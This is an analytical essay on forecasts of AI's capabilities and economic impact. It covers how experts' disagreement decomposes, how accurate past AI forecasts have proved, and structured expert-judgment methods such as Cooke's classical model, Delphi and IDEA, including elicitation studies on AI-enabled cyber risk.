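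If both forecasters accepted these combined figures and differed only in their probabilities, A would expect growth of 0.4 × 7.6 + 0.6 × 2.24 = 4.38%, and B would expect 2.78%. Each forecast is 0.804 percentage points from the midpoint, so the variance due to disagreement about AI's abilities is 0.804², or about 0.65.

Disagreement about effects is the variance between A and B within each scenario, which is 0.64 if progress is rapid and 0.04 otherwise. Weighting these by the scenarios' average probabilities, 25% and 75%, gives about 0.19. A and B therefore disagree mostly about how capable AI will be.

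The rest of the variance comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen and about growth within it. The next table compares the example with the economists' real forecasts.

| Share of the variance | A and B | Growth, 2025–29 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
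| Disagreement about effects | 3% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Disagreement about AI's abilities | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For growth, the economists' disagreement about AI's effects is about 50 times as large as their disagreement about its abilities. Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, highlights the related claim that only 5.2% of the variance lies between scenarios and is "attributable to disagreement about AI capabilities themselves". But nearly all of that 5.2% is each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen, rather than disagreement among them.

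The economists disagree about AI's progress, despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. These differences hardly affect the variance because the economists expect growth to be similar in every scenario. They expect rapid progress to add about one percentage point to growth, while A and B expect it to add more than five.

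The method also treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario, so it counts some disagreement about abilities as disagreement about effects. Judging by the spread of the economists' probabilities and the 0.6-point gap between their growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress, this misplaces perhaps two of the 16.1 points. With those points moved, disagreement about effects would still be about six times as large as disagreement about abilities, instead of 50 times.

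The conclusion is weaker for 2050 because the scenarios describe only what AI can do in 2030, so participants had to imagine the next 20 years themselves. If one economist expects progress to stop in 2031 and another expects it to continue, the method counts the difference as disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have interpreted the scenarios differently, but think this had little influence on the results, because the participants' written explanations described broadly similar AI.

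LEAP's impact question can't separate disagreement about whether very capable AI will arrive from disagreement about its effects. Suppose one panelist gives very capable AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040 and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of matching the Industrial Revolution's impact by then. Another puts these chances at 20% and 60%. If neither thinks weaker AI could have that impact, both give level 9 or above a probability of 12%. A sudden jump in AI's abilities would raise the second panelist's answer much more than the first's, but nobody could predict that from their ratings.

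### Did experts take rapid progress seriously?

Bayesian Investor was shocked by how little economic growth the other participants expected. He forecast 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with a 10% chance of less than 11%. After 20 years of 32% growth, the economy would be more than 250 times its starting size, compared with 1.6 times at 2.5%. He thinks many of the survey's forecasts will prove too low by a factor of about ten.

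He argues that population growth raises GDP, and that AI able to do most human work is equivalent to very fast population growth. New companies staffed mostly by AI could also replace slow-moving ones, which would shorten the usual delays in adopting technology. He suspects that the others never worked through these consequences and instead relied on historical growth rates, or assumed that progress would stop soon after 2030. He also doubts that the industry participants were typical. The invitation lists had 2,209 industry names, including duplicates, and only 30 people finished.

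Some economic models support him. In simulations from Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, world output grows by 12% a year once AI has automated 40% of tasks, even with several constraints on growth. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper that Anthropic published, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. But models depend heavily on their assumptions, and forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over a decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

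Many economists in the survey explained their caution by noting that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others cited shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Some thought rapid AI progress could itself reduce growth by causing unrest or a mass exit from work. The economists' forecasts were also much less certain under rapid progress, where the median economist's range for growth in 2045–49 was 1.0% to 7.0%.

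The disagreement depends largely on whether very capable AI would speed up its own adoption. If AI spreads the way electricity did, 3.5% is reasonable, because 2045–49 is only 15 to 19 years after the scenario's date. If AI can found and run companies, technologies that needed people to install them are poor precedents. The economists rely mostly on those precedents in their written explanations.

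Karger and colleagues concede part of the objection. They say participants may have relied too much on the historical data displayed prominently in the survey, and that their sample may lack the people who expect the fastest progress. They also report that participants who departed from the scenarios mostly assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. They take this as a sign that participants understood the scenarios in similar ways. But it also suggests that some weren't forecasting the rapid scenario as written, which includes robots that can work in any home or factory.

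## How accurate have the same forecasters been so far?

FRI will never score the impact ratings, but some of the panel's other forecasts about AI can already be checked against what happened. Forecasts by participants in FRI's 2022 tournament and by several hundred people who predicted AI's progress during 2025 have also been scored. All three groups mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do, but their errors about its effects on the world were less consistent. The more accurate forecasters' long-run expectations weren't noticeably higher or lower than those of the less accurate ones.

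### What a score can show

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score (lower is better) by reporting the probabilities they believe, but a single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If she gives 20% to an event and it happens, she scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 she would have got for answering 50%. Her 20% may still have been right, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five.

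Luck cancels out over many questions, but slowly. Suppose every event on a long list has a 70% chance, and Ann always answers 70% while Ben always answers 60%. When an event happens, Ann scores 0.09 and Ben 0.16. When it doesn't, Ann scores 0.49 and Ben 0.36. Ann's average lead is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01, which is tiny compared with how much the gap varies between questions. Her lead would take about 340 unrelated questions to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for ruling out luck. If Ben always answered 20% instead, about 13 would be enough. LEAP's first three surveys had 18 questions in total, which may be enough to identify very bad forecasters but not to rank good ones.

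### Two Millennium Prize Problems in one autumn

LEAP's clearest surprise so far comes from mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025. One question was how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and a quarter below 30%. For 2030 the median was 20%, according to a summary by Victoria Bazir.

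About a year later, AI had helped to solve two Millennium Prize problems. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The equations' solutions can sometimes "blow up", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, and the mathematicians who coordinated them didn't contribute as subject experts, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, quotes him as saying he discovered it "working with Claude", Anthropic's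 AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

Under the rule that Murphy and colleagues give, FRI can score the question as a yes only if the Clay institute reports that AI has found a solution, or that people who testify to substantial help from AI have found one. The help counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians agree that the AI-assisted part is original, important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI". If the institute reports nothing, the answer is no.

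The Riemann proof will probably pass. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute calls Alpöge's announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance", but says that rigorous human understanding of the proof is still to come. A strict judge could object that the institute has so far reported only an announcement, not a solution. The test of AI's contribution looks easier to meet. Alpöge steered the search, but he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, and people had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years.

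The Navier-Stokes case is almost the reverse, because AI did more of the work but people were already close. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted about progress that he and Alpöge had made on a research programme started by two other mathematicians, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). FRI's five mathematicians could reasonably decide that people would have solved the problem without AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute was also cautious, describing the problem as "apparently" settled in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026).

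FRI requires only one of the two, and its rule is much looser than the prize's. The Clay Mathematics Institute will consider a solution for the prize only after a qualifying outlet has published it, two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. If FRI had tied its question to the prize, a proof published in 2027 couldn't have counted before 2029, so the answer for the end of 2027 would have been no whatever AI had done.

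If FRI records a yes, the median expert's Brier score will be 0.64 for the 2030 forecast and 0.16 for the 2040 forecast. For 2040, the most confident quarter of the experts will score below 0.04 and the least confident quarter above 0.49. The most confident quarter may have understood AI's progress in mathematics better than the others, or they may give high probabilities to everything about AI.

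### Task lengths and benchmarks

In spring 2026, LEAP asked forecasters how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, Anthropic's Mythos preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was above the public's forecast and 18 minutes short of the experts'. The answer is the longest task length any model has reached, so it can only rise, and all three medians will almost certainly turn out too low.

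The panel also forecast when AI would reach eight-hour tasks at the same success rate. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings from 3.1 hours, so even if task length doubled only once a year after May 2026, it would reach eight hours around September 2027.

Scores on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check, followed a similar course. In LEAP's first survey, FRI told panelists that the best AI system had solved 19% of the problems as of April 2025. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark. In about eight months, the score had risen by 39% of the increase that experts expected over more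 than five years, and by 70% of the increase that the public expected.

LEAP's fifth survey asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting skill (Good Judgment, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, 2026). In July 2026, FRI announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters, meaning that their performance is statistically indistinguishable (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). Parity is short of beating them, so the announcement alone doesn't settle the survey question.

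### Where the panel may have expected too much

All these examples show forecasts that were too cautious, but early results could hardly show the opposite. For a question about whether AI will do something by 2040, the answer can become yes in 2026 but can't become no until 2040. Similarly, a benchmark record can exceed a low forecast at any time, but a high forecast can't fail until the deadline. Anyone who scores only the forecasts that events have overtaken will therefore conclude that the forecasters were too cautious, even if they were too optimistic about everything else.

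The forecasts most likely to prove too high are about adoption, and none can be checked before the end of 2027. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030. FRI estimated the share at 0.27% when it asked the experts, so the share would have to rise about 75-fold, more than doubling every year for five years.

Drug discovery is slow for reasons that better AI doesn't quickly remove. When FRI asked, US regulators had not approved any AI-discovered drug. Drugs take 10.5 years on average to get from first human trials to approval, and LEAP's earliest forecast, for 2027, counts only sales of drugs approved in 2026 or 2027. AI-discovered drugs have done well in the first phase of trials, with 80–90% succeeding. But only about 40% have succeeded in the second, about the historical average for all drugs.

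The starting point for AI use at work is uncertain. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. FRI had shown the panel a baseline of 2%, but the researchers who produced that figure later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The forecast is a ninefold rise from the baseline that panelists saw, but a little over a fourfold rise from the revised midpoint. In 2030, the panel could turn out to be right about the share of work hours but wrong about how much it grew.

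LEAP's outcomes are also few and closely related. The mathematics proofs, the FrontierMath scores and the software tasks all depend on how fast AI models improve in general, so a panel that underestimated this would be wrong on all of them. Statisticians estimate the number of independent observations as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of questions and r is their average correlation. Ten questions with an average correlation of 0.5 count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent questions. By this estimate, LEAP's record so far amounts to one or two pieces of evidence that experts underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve.

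### Forecasts for 2025

A survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, gives a fuller record because every question had the same deadline, the end of 2025. Most of the 421 respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw a greater than 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They were far more convinced than LEAP's panel that AI would have an enormous impact. The table, based on Epoch AI's analysis, lists their median forecasts and the results.

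| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
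| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close. The one large miss was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low, partly because some respondents thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores that might look like evidence of dangerous abilities. The FrontierMath forecast was very accurate, but partly by luck. OpenAI's o3 model raised the record from 2% to about 24% while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30% below the final score among people who answered before then and about 10% above it among those who answered later, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

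Forecasts of AI's effects on the world were worse. Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, while public concern was less than a third of its median forecast. Epoch AI points out that the revenue baseline was out of date, but even a respondent who started from the true figure of $6.4 billion and expected it to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion, which was still too low.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For RE-Bench, SWE-Bench Verified and OSWorld, 86–87% of the ranges contained it, so respondents were slightly underconfident. For revenue, only 58% did, so they were badly overconfident.

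The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously and 30% for biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show that the respondents forecast badly, but their largest error was on the weapons question, which matters a great deal for safety work. Many respondents hadn't expected models to give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

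### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament put the same questions to superforecasters and experts. In total, 169 people answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by mid-2025. The table gives the results reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. For AI, it lists the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

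| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 ($7.50 per kg) | $4.50 | $3.50 |
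| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 (0.01 million tonnes) | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Experts did better on AI, though how much better depends on the scoring rule. For the Olympiad, the Brier scores are 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts, a gap that looks modest. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Superforecasters score 3.8 and experts 2.5 on this rule, because the experts thought the result almost four times as likely. Both rules are valid, but the logarithmic score penalises forecasters more for nearly ruling out something that then happens.

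The experts did worse on green technology. They overestimated the amount of carbon captured 60-fold, compared with 32-fold for superforecasters. Perhaps specialists expect fast progress in their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture. If so, the experts' better record on AI isn't evidence that they understood it better.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, while a sample of educated members of the public did as badly as someone at the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing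 would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

Experts also did better in a more recent comparison limited to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. Todd has a stake in the argument because he wrote in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also rates his own forecasts as too slow.

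### Does short-run accuracy predict long-run views?

If the best short-run forecasters had also given the highest estimates of AI's long-run effects, that would be a good reason to believe the high estimates. FRI checked for this by comparing tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

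The 2025 survey also found a negligible difference in accuracy between people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 and those who expected it later. On the benchmark questions, the first group's average score was −0.014 and the second's was +0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and chance would produce a difference at least as large 39% of the time. As described earlier, the LEAP paper found no consistent difference in how much progress more and less accurate members of the public expected.

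These findings mean that nobody can use track records to dismiss either the people who give AI an impact rating of 9 or those who give it a 7. Giving more weight to accurate forecasters, as some formal methods do, would also have made little difference to the tournament's long-run estimates.

But FRI's test could easily have missed a real link between forecasting skill and long-run views, so the findings don't show that skill is irrelevant to long-run questions. With 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 is indistinguishable from zero, and luck in people's scores shrinks any real correlation. If the true correlation is 0.3 but only a quarter of the variation in scores comes from skill, the expected correlation in the data is 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, right at the limit of what FRI could detect. The participants were also mostly good forecasters, which makes any link harder to see.

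Short-run questions may also reward a habit of expecting little change. Assuming that nothing would change was a strong strategy for the tournament's 38 questions, partly because many were about unlikely events or slow trends. A forecaster with this habit would have scored well, and would probably also give AI a low impact rating. That score would not be evidence for the low rating if AI turned out to be a rare exception.

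As with the growth forecasts, people can agree about AI's abilities but expect very different effects. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who helped write a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress, and Ege Erdil, who expects transformative AI to take decades. They disagree much more about what good scores lead to than about the scores.

Still, the record gives some reason to think the panel's 2025 ratings were too low. Experts underestimated AI's abilities, and more capable AI should have a bigger impact, other things being equal. The adjustment should be modest, because the tournament's green technology forecasts were too optimistic. Like cheap hydrogen and carbon capture, most of AI's impact on society will depend on factories, customers and investment, whereas a higher benchmark score needs only a better model. However, AI companies' revenue also depends on customers and investment,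 and it grew much faster than even enthusiasts expected.

LEAP's questions about jobs, driverless taxis and drug sales will provide better tests, because they are closer than benchmark scores to what the impact scale measures. The first of them come due at the end of 2027. FRI could then check whether the panelists who did best on them had given AI higher or lower ratings in 2025. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

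## Does structured expert judgment give better estimates?

FRI pays panelists for accuracy but gives good and bad forecasters equal weight when it averages their answers. Structured expert judgment covers formal methods for questioning experts and combining their numerical estimates. Some test the experts first and give more weight to those who do well. Engineers began using such methods on a large scale in the 1970s, and volcanologists and public health agencies have since adopted them.

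### Cooke's classical model

In 1988, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, and two colleagues proposed what is now called the classical model, the best-known method that tests experts. The analyst asks the experts target questions, which nobody can answer yet, and mixes in seed questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

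For each question, every expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An expert who answers 10, 30 and 60 thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below 10, a 50% chance that it is below 30 and a 95% chance that it is below 60. Her three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she is well calibrated, the true values will fall into those intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

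The calibration score measures how well the seed questions fit that pattern. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, starts from this statistic:

2 × N × the sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s / p)

N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true values that fell into an interval, p is the share that should have fallen there, and ln is the natural logarithm. An interval that contains no true values adds zero. The table shows the calculation for two invented experts, Clara and Dan, on ten seed questions.

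| Interval | p | Clara's count | Clara's s × ln(s / p) | Dan's count | Dan's s × ln(s / p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0693 | 4 | 0.8318 |
| 5% to 50% | 0.45 | 4 | −0.0471 | 1 | −0.1504 |
| 50% to 95% | 0.45 | 4 | −0.0471 | 1 | −0.1504 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0693 | 4 | 0.8318 |
| Sum | | 10 | 0.0444 | 10 | 1.3627 |
| Statistic (sum × 20) | | | 0.888 | | 27.25 |

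The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance. The chi-square distribution, a standard curve for statistics of this kind, approximates this probability. It has three degrees of freedom here because any three of the shares determine the fourth. Clara scores about 0.83, the highest score possible with ten questions, because a perfect match would require half a true value to fall below her 5% quantile. Dan scores about 0.000005 because eight of the ten true values fell outside ranges he was 90% sure of.

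If calibration were the only score, experts could do well with vague answers. An expert who gave very wide ranges might see five true values fall on each side of her medians and none in the outer intervals, and her calibration score would still be 0.55. Cooke therefore added an information score, which measures how concentrated an expert's answers are. For each question, the analyst sets a range slightly wider than needed to cover all the experts' answers and the true value, then compares the expert's probabilities with an even spread over that range. The score for one question is the sum over the intervals of p × ln(p / r), where p is the probability the expert gives an interval and r is the fraction of the range it covers.

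Suppose the range is 0 to 100. If Clara answers 10, 30 and 60, these divide the range into intervals that cover 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of it, and her information score is 0.41. If Dan answers 25, 30 and 35, his information score is 1.77.

An expert's weight is the product of their calibration and information scores. If these answers are typical, Clara's weight is 0.83 × 0.41 = 0.34 and Dan's is 0.000009, so she has roughly 37,000 times his influence. Cooke intended calibration to dominate in this way. The information score mainly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated.

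Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Cooke needs the cut-off to prove that, in the long run, experts maximise their expected weight only by reporting what they believe. The proof doesn't determine its level, so the analyst tries different levels and keeps the one at which the experts' weighted average scores best on the seed questions. The analyst then uses that weighted average to answer the target questions.

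### Do the weights help?

Experts' estimates need testing because their accuracy varies widely. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Abigail Colson and Cooke report that under a third of the individual experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate. The panels had 4 to 21 experts. In a typical study, the best expert's calibration score was hundreds of thousands of times the worst expert's.

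The same 33 studies provide the main evidence on whether the weights improve the combined answer. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the weighted average with a plain average that counts every expert equally. The weighted average had the higher combined score (calibration times information) in 32 of the 33 studies. That result was nearly inevitable, because the comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to score the averages.

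They then calculated the weights from about 80% of each study's seed questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. The weighted average did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about one time in 1,000. But the typical advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4.

All of the remaining advantage came from narrower ranges. In the 80% test, the weighted averages were about twice as informative as the plain ones, but their calibration scores were only about three-quarters as high. A planner who wants a usable range may accept the lower calibration, but someone mainly worried about being surprised by an extreme outcome may well prefer the plain average.

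Critics had doubted that the weights would work on new questions. In 2008 Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the answer to that question. Weighting gave better results in 9 of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for weighting across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

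Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert says a coin lands heads 80% of the time and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they get equal weight, and the combined chance of tails is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined chance of tails falls to 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32%. The same happens with heads, so every removed toss is harder to predict than it should be. The reply is sound, and removing a fifth of the questions probably causes a milder form of the same bias, so 26 out of 33 may understate the case for weighting.

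*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), a paper on tracing materials through the economy, raises an objection that is harder to dismiss. Its review of early tests points out that they judged Cooke's method by the same formula that sets its weights. Colson and Cooke's test on new questions has the same problem because it still used the combined score. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues partly answered the objection by using a simpler measure. They found that the weighted average's median was closer to the truth than the plain average's in 74% of 75 million predictions, though this is less impressive than it sounds because the predictions come from repeated splits of just 62 studies.

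### Ice sheets and food prices

Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall used the classical model to estimate how much melting ice sheets will add to sea level as the climate warms, which is a distant and very uncertain target. In Colson and Cooke's recalculation, which covers ten experts and 11 seed questions, the plain average scored 0.49 for calibration and 0.52 for information. The weighted average scored 0.40 for calibration and 1.55 for information. The best single expert had exactly the same scores as the weighted average, so the weighting apparently gave that one person all the influence.

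The ice sheet study is also one of the seven in which weighting did worse than the plain average on new questions. Its combined score was 12% lower. One expert may have understood ice sheets better than the other nine, but 11 questions are weak evidence for ignoring the others.

Whatever the best way to combine their answers, the experts were estimating a quantity with a unit, not rating how much melting ice would matter to civilisation.

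Economists' seed and target questions can also concern the same kind of quantity. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used seed questions based on past changes in food prices and target questions about future changes under particular Brexit scenarios. This similarity makes it more plausible that skill on the seed questions carries over to the target questions.

### Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield framework

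Other methods try to improve the experts' answers through feedback or discussion, and usually don't score them. The oldest is Delphi, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces to a 1963 paper by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again, often for three rounds. Anonymity reduces group pressure because nobody knows which answers came from prominent experts. The summary can still anchor panelists, who may move towards the average just because it is the average. Delphi also has no built-in way to correct overconfidence.

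In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts give private estimates, discuss them, and then give private final estimates. Victoria Hemming and colleagues describe it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, written mainly for conservation researchers with small budgets. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and experts may keep their original estimates afterward. The analyst then combines the final estimates mathematically.

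To reduce overconfidence, IDEA asks experts for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two extremes, in that order. Asking for the extremes first makes people less likely to settle on a best guess and then adjust it too little. If an expert is only 60% sure of her range, the analyst can widen it.

In the Sheffield framework (SHELF), the experts also begin with private judgments, but they finish with a single distribution for the whole group. *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023) describes several ways to elicit the private judgments. In one, the roulette method, an expert places chips in columns that stand for ranges of values, so she can see the shape of her own uncertainty. The group then agrees on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion,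 which lets the experts compromise without giving up their own views. This step relies heavily on the facilitator, since a forceful participant can influence what everyone thinks the observer would conclude.

### Structured exercises on AI

A pilot exercise shows how much a group can matter. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used the IDEA protocol to ask seven cybersecurity experts how much AI would help a criminal gang create malware. They told the experts that the gang had a 25% chance of success without AI. For each of five hacking challenges of increasing difficulty, the experts estimated the gang's chance with an AI that could solve that challenge but nothing harder.

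Murray and colleagues split the experts into two groups, which discussed the challenges separately. After discussing the easiest challenge, all seven experts gave estimates between 25% and 30%. On the hardest, the three remaining members of one group gave 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two remaining members of the other both gave 38%. The first group came to see the challenges as close to real malware work, and the second as tidy puzzles with little bearing on it. One member of the second group wrote that the discussion had changed which question he thought he should be answering.

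With only five experts, the split could be an accident of who was in which group. Agreement between two experts on 38% is weaker evidence if they talked to each other first than if they reached it separately. An average of all five, about 58%, would not match any expert's view.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, larger IDEA exercise. Its model splits a ransomware attack on a smaller company into ten factors, including the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage. Nine of the 43 invited experts took part. The full design would have required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds, which is weeks or months of part-time work, so the organisers left out steps that were already likely to succeed.

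The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. The size of AI's effect on society has no upper limit either, so a panel rating AI's impact could agree fairly well on the chance of some event and still disagree enormously about its scale.

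Experts should arguably give wider ranges when their estimates are far from the group's average, if they take their colleagues' views seriously. In this exercise, the correlation between range width and distance from the group's average averaged 0.38, but it ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some experts' ranges are therefore much more informative about their uncertainty than others', and an analyst can't tell which without some kind of test.

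The largest recent exercise is a Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each AI risk in their own area, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

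The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments took no extra precautions. Their average for AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). That interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average and is a poor measure of how far individual experts disagreed. Saeri and colleagues report that when judging severity, the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, even after three rounds of feedback.

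This format is close to LEAP's impact question, except that it attaches numbers to the levels. The numbers help, but they don't make the levels equivalent. Murray, Quarks and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so AI could plausibly add $100 billion in losses without causing harm comparable to a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues similarly think authoritarian lock-in might belong at the same level as far more than a million deaths.

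None of these exercises weighted experts by performance. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be less well calibrated than people with a forecasting record. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that elicitation is expensive and that few experts know both AI development and the field where the harm would occur.

Some researchers are therefore trying language models as substitutes for human experts. In the ransomware exercise, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. For now, simulated experts seem least useful for estimating quantities, where human experts disagree most.

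### Seed questions for a scale without units

FRI can't apply the classical model to the impact scale as it stands. A panelist could give quantiles for AI's level, such as 6.5, 8 and 9.6, but the seed questions would need technologies whose true level is known, and no list of those exists. Even for railways in 1890, economists' estimates of the effect on GDP differ by a factor of nine.

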